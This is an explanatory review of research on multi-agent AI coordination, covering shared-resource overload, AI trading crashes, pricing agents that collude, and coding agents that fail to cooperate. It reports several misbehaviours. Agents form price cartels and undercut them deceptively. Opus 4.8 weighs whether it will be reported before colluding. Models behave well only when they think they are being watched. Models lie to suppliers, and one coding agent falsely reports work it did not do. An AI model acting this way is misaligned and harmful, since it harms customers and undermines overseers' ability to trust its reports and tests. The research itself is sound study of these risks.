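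The coin-flip comparison is also a little unfair to the models. They were told to maximise their own score, and if the other three agents flip coins, an agent wins half the time by requesting and one time in eight by staying away. Four self-interested players using the same random strategy would settle on requesting about 65% of the time, which overloads the system in about 57% of rounds. The small models' result is close to that, so much of their overload may come from the incentives. The large models did worse, which the incentives alone don't explain.

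A shared bias explains some of Mori and Johnson's results better than the variance formula above, which they use to explain the failures. In groups of three agents sharing one unit, all-optimist groups overloaded the system in 89% of rounds, trend-followers in 81% and contrarians in 70%. The measured correlations within these groups were weak. The optimists failed because nearly all of them requested the resource in nearly every round. Cautious agents overloaded the system in only 25% of rounds, about the same as random choice at the right rate.

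*Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) tested capability more directly by mixing a stronger and a weaker Gemini model in groups of 11. The agents played the minority game, a relative of the El Farol problem in which agents choose between two sides and the less crowded side wins. A single strong agent earned slightly more than the weak ones. This advantage disappeared with two or three strong agents, and with six, the strong agents earned 0.33 points per round less than the weak ones. The strong agents' choices had a correlation of about 0.25, while the weak agents' choices were almost uncorrelated. This was a pilot with one to three runs for each group, so the exact point at which the advantage disappears is uncertain, but the strong agents earned less than the weak ones in both runs with six strong agents.

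### Draining an energy reserve

Unlike crowding a bar, overusing a fishery or an aquifer leaves less for later. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, July 2026) studied this kind of resource. Four copies of one model each managed a household's electricity for 24 rounds. Every household had 7.25 kWh of spare energy by day and needed 10 kWh at night, which left the group 11 kWh short each night. The agents could cover this shortfall from a shared reserve, reduce their use, or fall back on the utility grid. They were told to keep their own supply running and warned that heavy use could reduce everyone's future supply. They could not communicate or see what the others had taken.

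The reserve held up to 60 kWh, started at 30, and refilled fastest when half full. The researchers changed only the refill rate. When the reserve could regain 11 kWh or more per round, groups of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all kept it at a healthy level, apart from slight dips in the Gemini groups. When it could regain at most 10 kWh per round, groups of all three models overdrew it. When the most it could regain was 9.17 kWh per round, 29 of 30 groups effectively emptied it.

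The shortfall in that last condition is small. Each agent had to give up less than half a kilowatt-hour a night to keep the reserve stable. If they all take their full 2.75 kWh, the reserve falls by 1.8 kWh on the first night. But a reserve below half full refills more slowly, so each night's loss is bigger than the last. Ignoring wear on the reserve, it is empty by the tenth night. The models took longer to empty it, 14 to 20 nights on average, and over 93% of the energy they had to take from the grid came in the second half of the run.

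Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that a single planner could have preserved the reserve, and so could four selfish households that valued each round at 95% of the one before. Households that valued each round at 90% of the one before would have drained the reserve much as the models did. Selfishness alone therefore doesn't explain the result. The agents behaved as if they were impatient, though they may just have misunderstood how the reserve refilled.

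More reasoning helped only Gemini, whose average shortfall below the healthy level dropped from 46% to 10% at high effort. The results for GPT and Grok did not change significantly. No group mixed different models, so the experiments don't show how much of the failure came from similarity. Since groups of each model drained the reserve, there is little reason to expect that a mixed group would have saved it.

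### Automated wealth managers that sell together

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, October 2026) examines what would happen if millions of people let AI agents manage their savings. It simulates a market based on 33 years of real share returns. Each client's agent predicts which shares will do well, trades on that prediction, and runs an automatic risk check every day.

Kohli measures similarity by the number of independent investors that would produce the same swings in demand. This number is *N*/[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*], the number of agents divided by the bracket in the variance formula. The 100 agents with a correlation of 0.2 count as about five independent investors, and adding more agents never raises the number above 1/*r*. Kohli estimates that when one provider handles 80.5% of chatbot use, as in September 2026, the agents' views are equivalent to those of about 2.0 independent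 investors, however many clients the agents serve. Spreading clients evenly over a very large number of providers would raise this only to 3.5, because different companies' models also tend to agree.

In the simulation, market-wide selling came from the agents' risk checks, not from this agreement. Half of the agents reduced their holdings when prices became more volatile, and 30% halved theirs after a 15% loss. Their sales pushed prices down and made them more volatile, which triggered more sales. The Flash Crash had a similar feedback loop, and these agents' risk rules are also reactive. Shared views caused crowding in particular shares but left the total amount invested about the same, because an agent that comes to prefer one share usually buys it by selling another.

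Agents that checked daily and traded at once caused 1.5 to 1.9 times as much severe selling as a traditional automated adviser that had the same views and risk rules but reviewed clients monthly on staggered dates. When Kohli replayed the 2020 crash with agents holding 10% of the market, the total fall was 8.6 percentage points larger. In the slower decline of 2008, the agents sold early and the market's lowest point was no lower.

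The remedies differed sharply in their effect on severe falls, measured as the five-day drop that the agents' own trading causes in the worst 1% of cases:

| Remedy | Change in severe falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers instead of one dominant provider | no measurable change |
| Much more personalised views | 6% larger |
| Strong random noise in each agent's views | 12% larger |
| Spreading each trade over five days | 24% smaller |
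| A limit on the agents' combined daily trading | 35% smaller |
| Different risk settings for different agents | 52% smaller |
| The last three together | 63% smaller |

The combination had no measurable cost for clients, and it reduced severe falls by 59% to 70% under 14 alternative sets of assumptions. But Kohli notes that the simulation leaves out traders who anticipate the agents' sales. A planning agent might sell before the others, as one could have done in the Flash Crash. A rule that spreads sales over five days would give it more time to do so.

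*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) is less hopeful. It treats a shared model as a common exposure that adding agents cannot dilute, and argues that only preventing the failure or removing the exposure lowers the minimum risk. Kohli finds a similar minimum for the agents' views, but the remedies in that study work because the worst selling has a different cause.

### Won't real agents be different from one another?

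Most of these experiments used identical agents in identical situations. Anthropic expects agents in the world to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude. That must be right to some extent, but there are two reasons to doubt that the variation will be enough to prevent overloads.

Models from different companies may behave similarly. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each response explained by the gap between price and value, then compared the rest. Pairs of more capable models were more alike, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Averaging over any number of such models would remove only about half of a single model's variance. Kohli's ceiling of 3.5 investors is based on this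 estimate. The 21 pairs all come from the same seven models, so they are weaker evidence than 21 independent comparisons would be, but they are still a reason not to rely on using different suppliers to make agents behave differently.

Agents' contexts also tend to become alike at the worst times. In a crash, a million savings agents that usually have different clients to think about all see the same falling prices. Ross and colleagues found that agreement among agents helped when their information was accurate, because their trades moved the price closer to the asset's value. When every agent read the same false commentary about that value, pricing errors rose to five to seven times those in a market of random traders.

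Using different models can still limit the damage when one of them is misled. In Kohli's simulation, misleading the dominant provider's model pushed the market down by about 1.05%, against 0.19% when the model served only a tenth of clients. The evidence on whether diversity reduces crowding is mixed. In Johnson (2026), *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, seven agents running small, old language models competed for a shared resource. Diverse agents that learned from experience caused more overload than agents choosing independently at random with the right probability when capacity was below about half the number of agents, and less when it was above that. Identical agents that learned performed worst under scarcity, so diversity was still better than copies, although the paper presents its result as a warning about diversity.

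### Randomness and a shared forum

Agents could avoid all making the same choice by choosing at random. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) reports a proof that identical agents without randomness cannot reach the best outcome in certain coordination games. In *Theory of Scene* (2026), identical agents that needed to pick different targets all picked the same one, collided, revised their choices in the same way and collided again. Asking each agent to predict the others' choices helped, but labelling one of them "Leader" did not, because the label didn't determine which agent should take which target.

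Language models are poor at producing randomness themselves. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, asked groups of four agents to decide separately whether to participate, with a target participation rate of one third. The prompt included an irrelevant identifier, a long string of random digits and letters. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to read it as a number and participate if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range. This works well if each agent has its own identifier, but when all four had the same one, about 90% of groups were unanimous, compared with the roughly 20% expected from independent choices. The average participation rate was still close to the target, so testing agents individually would have missed the problem.

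Telling the agents to choose randomly and independently reduced unanimity only to 60–70%. Giving each agent its own random number worked much better, and three models followed the number in all 768 answers. The same idea worked less well for Chong and colleagues, who told agents they could use a private random number or ignore it. The strong model's choices matched a simple rule based on the number only 58% of the time, when chance would give 50%, probably because the agents had no target rate to apply the number to. A designer should therefore generate the number in ordinary code and specify what the agent must do with it.

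The randomness also has to be in the decision that causes the problem. Noise in the wealth managers' views made them trade more and left their risk checks synchronised, whereas varying their risk settings made them less likely to sell at the same time. Random choice wastes capacity too, because keeping the chance of overload near 2% in the example with 100 agents means leaving an average of 10 of the 60 places empty. A selfish agent that notices the empty places has a reason to stop following the rule.

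Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on shared practices, but says the forum's success depends on the agents' instructions and motives and on how readily the model collaborates. Anthropic's own experiments show that communication isn't enough. The agents that built the many ray tracers and compilers could communicate, and in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with messages, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time. A forum can also help sellers agree on prices, as the next section discusses.

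A forum is more promising if it assigns places instead of only hosting a discussion. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* describes a method in which each agent broadcasts a random string, and the strings determine the agents' order. With 100 agents and 60 places, the first 60 in the order would go and the other 40 would wait, so every place would be filled and the system would never overload. Agents could cheat by choosing a string that puts them near the front, so the forum should draw the strings itself. It would also need to be able to turn away an agent that came out of turn.

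## Pricing agents that collude

A forum that helps agents share a scarce resource can also help shops agree to overcharge customers. Simple learning programs can reach high prices even without exchanging messages, but only after very long training. Language models can do it within a few rounds, because they have already learned what a price war is.

### From learning programs to language models

Many online sellers already let software set their prices. A 2016 study cited in *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) found repricing programs widespread on Amazon Marketplace, which implies that much of the competition there is between programs.

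The best-known evidence that such programs can collude comes from Emilio Calvano and three co-authors (2020). They put Q-learning programs, the reactive kind also used in the trading experiments, into a simulated market where sellers repeatedly set prices. The programs could not communicate and nobody told them to cooperate, yet they came to charge more than the competitive price. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, its rival cut too, and then both prices gradually climbed back. That is what one would expect if the threat of a price war was keeping prices up. The programs took hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, which would amount to centuries for a shop that changed its prices once a day.

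Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also review doubts about this research. Whether high prices last depends on the timing of the sellers' moves and on what the sellers can observe. Some apparent collusion may come from programs that explored too little to discover that a lower price would earn more. The timid traders in the market simulations also explored too little.

A language model's training data includes accounts of cartels, price wars and antitrust cases, so it doesn't have to learn how to collude by trial and error. It can propose a deal in plain English, or keep its price high to signal that a rival should do the same.

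### When a high price can last

Suppose three sellers each pay 10 per unit for the same product. Each round, 30 customers each buy one unit from the cheapest seller, as long as the price is no more than 15. Economists call this a Bertrand game. If the sellers play only once, they end up charging close to 10, because any seller with a higher price loses all its customers to a slightly cheaper one.

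If all three charge 15, they share the customers and make 50 each. A seller who charges 14.99 instead gets all 30 customers and makes almost 150. The others can punish this by charging 10 from then on, so nobody makes a profit.

Whether the threat works depends on the discount factor *δ*, the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. It covers both impatience and the chance that the game ends, so it plays the same part as *w* did in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Let *n* identical sellers share the monopoly profit *M*, the most they could earn together in a round:

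Keeping the price high: *M*/*n* + *δM*/*n* + *δ*²*M*/*n* + … = (*M*/*n*)/(1 − *δ*)

Undercutting: *M* now and nothing afterwards

Keeping the price high is at least as good when 1/*n* ≥ 1 − *δ*, or:

*δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

The minimum is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.67 for three and 0.875 for eight. Collusion gets harder as the group grows because each seller has a smaller share to protect and more to gain by taking everyone else's.

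But sellers who change prices often can easily meet this condition. A seller who values profit a year from now at 90% of profit today has a daily discount factor of about 0.9997, which under the formula is high enough to sustain a cartel of more than 3,000 sellers. Nobody expects to see a cartel that large, so other obstacles must matter more than this condition.

One of these is slow detection. If an undercutter keeps the whole market for *k* rounds before the others respond, the condition becomes *δ*^*k* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*. With *δ* at 0.95, a cartel of eight sellers has to respond within two rounds, while a cartel of three can take up to seven. Cartels are therefore more stable when prices are public than when sellers can offer secret discounts.

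The sellers also have to settle on a price. The same threat can support a price of 15, 12 or 10.50, and the formula doesn't determine which one they choose. People usually agree on a price by talking to each other, and those conversations are also how they get caught.

### Price floors by the third round

As part of the group experiments described in the previous section, Anthropic tested how language-model agents deal with both obstacles. Three to eight agents played a Bertrand pricing game, each paying the same wholesale price and trying to maximise its own profit.

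Agents with a private back-channel began colluding almost at once. In its opening message in round 1, one agent pointed out that they all paid 10 and that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". It also proposed dividing the market, offering to coordinate "who covers which niches". By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors.

Anthropic then removed all direct communication. The agents could still see one another's prices on a public listings board, and they matched them to the penny. The board would have solved both problems, since it showed any undercutting immediately and gave every agent a price to copy.

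Matching prices are weaker evidence of collusion than an agreed floor, because sellers with identical costs would also charge identical prices if they competed as hard as they could. That price, though, would be close to 10. Anthropic describes the matching as collusion but doesn't give the matched price, so it is hard to say how much customers would have lost.

### Sellers that run different models

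Anthropic links this collusion to the agents' tendency to act alike, which can eliminate ordinary competition. If that were the whole explanation, a market where each shop used a different company's model should be less prone to collusion.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested this with the cheapest model from each of four providers. Four sellers set prices for 200 periods without communicating. Customers preferred cheaper products but did not all buy the cheapest, so an undercut seller kept some of its business. Lee ran 11 kinds of market 20 times each: four with a single model, six with two sellers of one model and two of another, and one with all four models.

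Markets with only Claude or only Gemini sellers captured 72% to 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would earn, and DeepSeek markets captured 24%. GPT markets captured none of it, even though their prices drifted above the monopoly level. The GPT sellers seem to have made a mistake that hurt both themselves and their customers. A regulator who looked for collusion only in unusually high profits would miss these high prices.

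Mixing models did not by itself reduce collusion. Gemini opened with the highest price and settled highest, and mixed markets that included it were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models. Claude opened lower and followed its rivals' prices down, so mixed markets that included it were less collusive. Only the market with all four models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

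Gemini did the most to raise prices but took the smallest share of the extra profit. Claude took a larger share, and DeepSeek took the largest. Economists expect price leaders to gain less because rivals can charge slightly less and take some of their customers. This gives a company some reason not to choose a model that leads prices up, though a company that looks only at its own rising profit may never notice that its rivals are doing better.

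In Lee's result, different language models apparently can recognize each other's high prices as invitations to collude, or at least behave as if they do. This makes the earlier case, in which a Q-learner could not recognize a language model's high price as an invitation, less reassuring.

### Dividing the market, and a ban that didn't work

Sellers can also collude by dividing products between them. Suppose two companies sell the same two products, which cost nothing to make, and the price of each product is 12 minus the total number of units on sale. If they compete in both, each company sells 4 units of each product at a price of 4 and makes 32 in all. If each drops a different product and leaves it to the other, each sells 6 units at a price of 6 and makes 36, so profits rise by an eighth and prices by half.

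Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues studied Cournot markets, in which sellers choose quantities and the price depends on the total. Lin and colleagues (2024) had found that language-model sellers with a memory of past rounds could divide such markets between them without communicating. The new study ran pairs of sellers under three sets of rules, with 90 runs for each set. Three of the six pairings used the same model twice, and three used different models.

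With no special rules, half of the runs ended in severe collusion. In a second set of runs, the researchers gave the agents a written constitution that prohibited collusion, but this brought no reliable improvement. In a third set, they published rules that listed the penalties for coordinating and the ways to return to good standing. Software checked the public market results for signs of coordination, applied the penalties and kept a permanent log. Severe collusion fell to 5 of 90 runs (5.6%).

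The formula above suggests why penalties worked better than the written ban. A penalty can make colluding less profitable than competing, whereas an instruction doesn't change the profit from a high price. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that warning seller agents against collusion was often not enough when nothing in the environment enforced the warnings. The agents could begin to collude tacitly even without a channel for coordinating.

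The 5.6% may make the penalties look somewhat more effective than they were, because both the penalties and the main measures of success were based on the structure of the market. Agents could have learned to avoid the patterns that the software detected and cooperated in some less visible way. Even so, two sellers that must avoid dividing up the products have lost one of the easiest ways to collude.

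### Cartels between vending machines

The longest public record of language models forming cartels comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses. In its simulation Vending-Bench, a model gets $500, a vending machine, and one year to make as much money as it can. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location. They can message and trade with one another, and customers almost always choose the cheapest option.

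Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel in an early Arena test. Later models varied a great deal, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* and Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026):

| Claude model | Behaviour towards competitors |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Rejected collusion, citing ethics and integrity |
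| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview | Formed price cartels |
| Opus 4.8 | Still fixed prices, but less often |
| Fable 5 | Was the only model to start price collusion in games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 |
| Opus 5 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games |
| Opus 5.5 | Considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, and never took part |

Before one of these deals, Opus 4.8's written reasoning covered whether another agent might report it for collusion, since the simulation has a tool for reporting unfair behaviour. It concluded that nothing in the rules forbade coordinating prices, agreed to the deal and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. A little later it wrote that "the collusion held perfectly". In other cases it put the formula's threat into words, warning rivals who had cut their prices that they would run out of money first in a price war.

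Other cartels fell apart quickly. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of a game between GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Kimi K3, in which all three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Because customers nearly always bought the cheapest drink, undercutting the others by one cent could nearly triple Sol's profit until they reacted. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that Opus 5 broke truces 11 times in all, Sol twice and Kimi once.

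Under strict game theory, none of these cartels should have formed. If everyone knows which day is the last, nobody has a reason to keep the price up on that day. The threat of a price war then deters nobody from cutting prices the day before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier day, back to the start of the year. The models either did not reason that far or did not expect their rivals to.

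### Which training produced the cartels

Anthropic has partly explained the differences between its models. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, Anthropic had trained the earlier Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. Anthropic found that this training had unintentionally contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and removed it for Opus 4.8.

Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 but earned less. On the version of Vending-Bench without rivals, it finished with $2,992 at maximum reasoning effort, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. At high effort, a lower setting, the gap was much smaller, with $5,787 for Opus 4.8 and $7,971 for Opus 4.7. Anthropic attributes the drop to weaker bargaining and to scams, and Andon Labs found Opus 4.8 sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7. The smaller gap at high effort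 suggests the missing training was not the only cause. Andon Labs suspects the extra reasoning at maximum effort filled the model's limited memory, so it had to summarise its records more often and forgot more.

Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, connects the same training to the cartels and writes that the behaviour disappeared once Anthropic removed that training. This goes further than the evidence, because Anthropic linked the training to dishonesty, not price-fixing, and Andon Labs still found Opus 4.8 fixing prices. The training probably made cartels more common, but something else must also lead models to form them. A general drive to reach the assigned goal would be enough to explain this, because a cartel is a fairly obvious way to make more money.

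Andon Labs noticed that when Opus 4.8 refused to take an unethical action, it seemed worried about consequences rather than ethics. It often recognised that it was in a simulation, and sometimes reasoned about what punishments the designers might have built in. A model that refuses for this reason may collude wherever it thinks nobody is checking. Knowing the law isn't enough to prevent collusion either. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, but later moved towards similar coordination.

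Opus 5.5's results are more encouraging, because it refused to collude and still ran its business competently. It averaged $9,235 in the games without rivals, less than Opus 5's $11,182 but far more than Opus 4.8. In the Arena, GPT-6 Sol won three of its four games against Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, although none of the three colluded. All three models lied to their suppliers, so training a model not to collude evidently doesn't make it honest in the rest of its business.

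### Why competition law looks for an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. European Union law similarly covers agreements and "concerted practices" between companies. US courts have long held that rivals do not break the law merely by watching and following one another's prices. A court could hardly order a petrol station to ignore the price across the road, and identical prices can result from fierce competition.

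Anthropic's two experiments fall on opposite sides of this line. In the experiment with a back-channel, the agents' messages about price floors would give an investigator good evidence of an agreement, although a court might still have to decide whether a company is bound by a deal its software made without its knowledge. In the experiment without one, the investigator would have only matching prices. If a company stops its agents from messaging competitors, the agents could therefore keep colluding without leaving evidence of an agreement.

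Authorities have had the most success against collusion when people made the agreement and software carried it out. In 2015 the US Department of Justice charged David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon Marketplace, with conspiring with other sellers to fix prices and using pricing algorithms to do it. Topkins pleaded guilty.

Cases in which competitors use the same pricing software are harder to judge. In 2024, the Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, alleging that it used confidential data from competing landlords. The settlement the department proposed in November 2025 would restrict the use of such data. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), by contrast, a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed pricing software from the same company. The guests who sued no longer argued on appeal that the hotels had conspired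 with one another.

California has since passed a law, in force from January 2026, that bans using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy and coercing others to adopt the prices it recommends. But two shops that buy separate agents, share no confidential data and have never been in contact would not obviously fall under the law or the theories in any of these cases, even if their agents kept prices as high as a cartel would.

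Goldstein's proposal to look at collusive outcomes would close the gap, and the penalties in the quantity-setting experiment are a working example of this approach. The approach is much easier to apply in a simulation, where the researchers know what competitive behaviour would look like. A regulator who underestimated a shop's costs could fine the shop for charging a competitive price.

A more modest option is to test pricing agents before companies use them. A regulator could put an agent in a simulated market with a back-channel and see whether it proposes a price floor. This test would have caught many of the agents described here, but it might miss one that realised it was being tested.

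### How far these results apply to real markets

Laboratory markets make collusion easier partly because they have few sellers, while some real markets have hundreds. A large number of sellers matters mainly because it raises the chance that at least one refuses to join, and less because of its effect on the patience condition. When customers buy from the cheapest seller, a single refusal is enough to ruin the cartel.

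Anthropic's sellers also had identical costs, so they had no reason to disagree about who should give way. In the example with three sellers, suppose one pays 6 for the product while the others pay 10. It could charge 9.99, serve all 30 customers and make about 120 a round, because its rivals cannot match that price without losing money. An equal share of the cartel's customers at 15 would bring it only 90. To keep it in the cartel, the others would have to offer it a larger share, which takes more bargaining and leaves less for them.

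In real markets, high prices also attract new sellers, who can win customers by charging less, whereas the groups in these experiments never changed. Real shops sell products that differ in quality and offer private discounts, which make it harder to tell whether a rival is undercutting the collusive price.

These are good reasons not to expect a cartel in every market that uses AI agents. They are weaker for markets that resemble the experiments, with a few large sellers, similar costs, public prices and high barriers to entry. Lee's markets show that sellers can collude without using the same model. Entry may also protect customers less than it used to, since a newcomer could use a pricing agent that understands within a few rounds why the existing sellers want to avoid a price war.

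## Coding agents that share one project

The pricing agents in the previous section needed only a few messages to agree on a price. Coding agents often exchange far more messages and still fail to combine two small changes to one program, because they have to agree on names, data formats, the order of steps and who edits which lines, rather than on a single number. Failing to agree on these details is miscoordination. Coding agents can also come into conflict over the project when their users want incompatible things.

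### Two agents and two features

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) tested whether coding agents can work in pairs. Each of its 652 tasks consists of an open-source project and two features to add to it. Each agent gets one feature and can't see the description of the other feature. The two features usually require changes to overlapping code, but the researchers wrote a joint solution to make sure the features are compatible.

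The agents work at the same time on separate copies of the project, so neither can see the other's edits. They can send each other messages, which arrive immediately. Software then merges the two sets of changes, and a small model resolves trivial conflicts such as different indentation. The pair succeeds only if the merged program passes the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent added both features.

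| Model | Solved by one agent | Solved by a pair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 6% | 5% |

Across all five models, pairs solved 46% fewer tasks than single agents. The features were small, averaging about 52 changed lines, so their size doesn't explain the drop. Coding skill didn't protect a model either, since MiniMax-M2 lost the largest share of its successes when paired, although it was much better at coding than the Qwen models.

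Larger groups did worse on a set of 46 tasks, with success falling from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30% with four. If each extra agent brought another feature that had to pass its tests, some of the drop may come from the added features alone. Two features that each work 83% of the time will both work about 69% of the time, and four will all work about 47% of the time, which is still well above the measured 30%.

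### Why the pairs failed

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps communicating. This reduced clashing edits but made no significant difference to their success. Pairs in which an agent sent a plan in its first turn had clashes 29.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% for other pairs. Khatua and colleagues explain why fewer clashes didn't lead to more success by distinguishing where agents edit from what they build. In one failed run, the agents agreed exactly which lines each would change but never discussed the values their code should use, so their edits merged without a clash but the program didn't work.

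The researchers also read 50 failed runs closely and assigned each a main cause:

- **Wrong expectations of the partner (42%).** One agent explained what it was doing, and the other carried on as if that work didn't exist. In one case both agents announced their plans for the same file, and one then wrote its code as though the other's addition would never arrive.
- **Broken commitments (32%).** An agent promised to add a check at lines 100–104 and later reported that it had done so, but the merged program had no such check. Its partner couldn't have found out, because it was working on a separate copy.
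- **Poor communication (26%).** An agent asked which of two approaches its partner preferred, got no answer, and had to guess.

These percentages come from people's judgements about a small sample, so the order of the causes matters more than the exact figures. The most common cause was a failure to use information the agent already had. Khatua and colleagues suspect that training is partly to blame, because models learn to distrust claims they can't verify. An agent working on a separate copy can't verify anything its partner reports. They suggest agents should back up promises with something checkable, such as the exact first line of a function the other agent will need to call.

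Success rates were higher in a May rerun with GPT-5.5, for which CooperBench (2026) reported 56% for single agents and 51% for pairs that could see each other's code through a shared repository. The rerun changed the agents' software as well as the model, so the improvement may not come entirely from the model. The shared repository also created a new problem in 32% of pairs, where the agents copied from each other until only one of the two features was left and both submitted identical code.

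Giving the pair some organisation helped more. Success rose to 61% when one agent led and both shared a task list and a scratchpad for notes. In a sample of about 50 tasks, removing the scratchpad cut successes from 31 to 15, and removing the task list cut them to 20. The lead helped mainly by combining both features into one program and rerunning the tests, which was neither agent's job in an ordinary pair. To do this, the lead typically worked for another two minutes after its partner had finished.

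Coding agents may not need a permanent leader to work together. *Relic* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 26 of 47 CooperBench tasks when working alone, and 13 when two agents worked as an ordinary pair. Two equal agents solved 28 with the Relic system, which organises them without a fixed leader.

### When the agents work for different people

The CooperBench agents knew they had a partner, but in a large company, two developers may each send an agent to change the same code without knowing about each other. To study this, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues built 155 pairs of tasks (*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, 2026). In "complementary" pairs, the two changes must fit together, for example because one agent's code calls the other's. In "contradictory" pairs, both tasks require changes to the same code, and the obvious solutions are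 incompatible, but there is a solution that satisfies both.

Claude Opus 4.8 attempted 85 of these pairs under various arrangements:

| Arrangement | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both tasks | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two agents, each told that the other exists | 26% | 60% |
| Two agents that can exchange messages | 20% | 63% |
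| Two agents that exchange messages and know each other's task | 56% | 83% |
| Two agents working one after the other | 54% | 77% |

Six combinations of other models and software showed the same pattern on contradictory tasks. Taking turns worked well, but a company with hundreds of agents can't make each one wait for all the others.

Messages alone helped so little mainly because the agents handled them badly. In conversations about contradictory tasks, the agents discussed the right piece of code 88% of the time and reached a concrete agreement 59% of the time. But they checked for messages mostly at the start and end of their work. They left about a third of the messages unread and read only about a fifth before their first edit. Some pairs agreed on a correct design and still failed, sometimes because each agent left the merging to the other.

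Knowing the partner's task changed what the agents talked about. In 85% of conversations about contradictory tasks, they put one agent in charge of the disputed code. Runs where they did this succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the rest. In some cases one agent did both tasks and the other withdrew. That works for two agents, but there is little point in having a hundred if most of them withdraw.

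Giving agents more information could also do harm. When agents took turns, Mediratta and colleagues let some of them see the history of the previous agent's edits. Agents with the history overwrote their predecessor's work in 30% of handovers, compared with 15% without it. The transcripts suggest that agents compared those edits with their own instructions and mistook them for failed attempts at the same task. Without the history, they sometimes accepted the edits as part of the program and built on them.

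Agents that schedule meetings have similar problems, so the difficulty isn't specific to code. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (Chugh, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a professor's agent and a student's agent, both running GPT-5.4, exchanged an average of 162 messages about a single meeting, largely because they kept acknowledging each other's acknowledgements. In another test, a professor's agent running Opus 4.8 had to find a time that suited seven teaching assistants. It failed in all ten runs when it handled each conversation separately, and succeeded in nine when it could see all of them together.

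### Building a game and searching for flaws

Anthropic's experiments with Claude agents used much larger groups. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable on the web. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the group shared a forum and a code repository. To add its work to the main version, an agent had to open a pull request, a proposal that someone then merges or rejects.

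Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents were very bad at sharing a project. In groups of 80, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively, but merged few of them. The pull requests often clashed, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their pull requests, but they avoided clashes by hardly working together. The typical agent wrote nearly all the code in its own files and left other agents' files alone. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still merged most of their work.

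Keeping to one's own files is sensible up to a point, and some of the successful CooperBench pairs did it, but it doesn't ensure that the files work together. We can't tell from the game experiment how much this mattered, because all the games were bad. They ran at speeds unsuited to people and had baffling interfaces. Anthropic blames the models' poor taste in games, which better coordination wouldn't fix. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

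Searching for security flaws suited the agents much better. Anthropic gave 45 agents a forum and asked them to find flaws in 15 open-source projects and review one another's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Independent agents, each assigned a particular part of the code, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens.

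That is about three times as many flaws per token, but the comparison is skewed in the group's favour because about half of its findings were outside the core code, where the independent agents had been told to search. Within the core code, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable. The group's advantage was that its members could choose where to look, build their own tools and specialise in certain kinds of flaw. The two methods had only 12 findings in common, so using both would find more than using either alone.

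Searching for flaws divides easily among agents because one that misses a flaw doesn't spoil anyone else's search. Agents can also build on each other's work if the parts have fixed boundaries and something checks them. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. One agent led, the rest claimed tasks through a shared database, and a program checked every proof before any agent relied on it. In earlier attempts, agents had lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Sharing work is easier with a proof than with a fantasy game, because two agents don't need to discuss whether a proved statement is good enough to use.

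### Three copies told to use three languages

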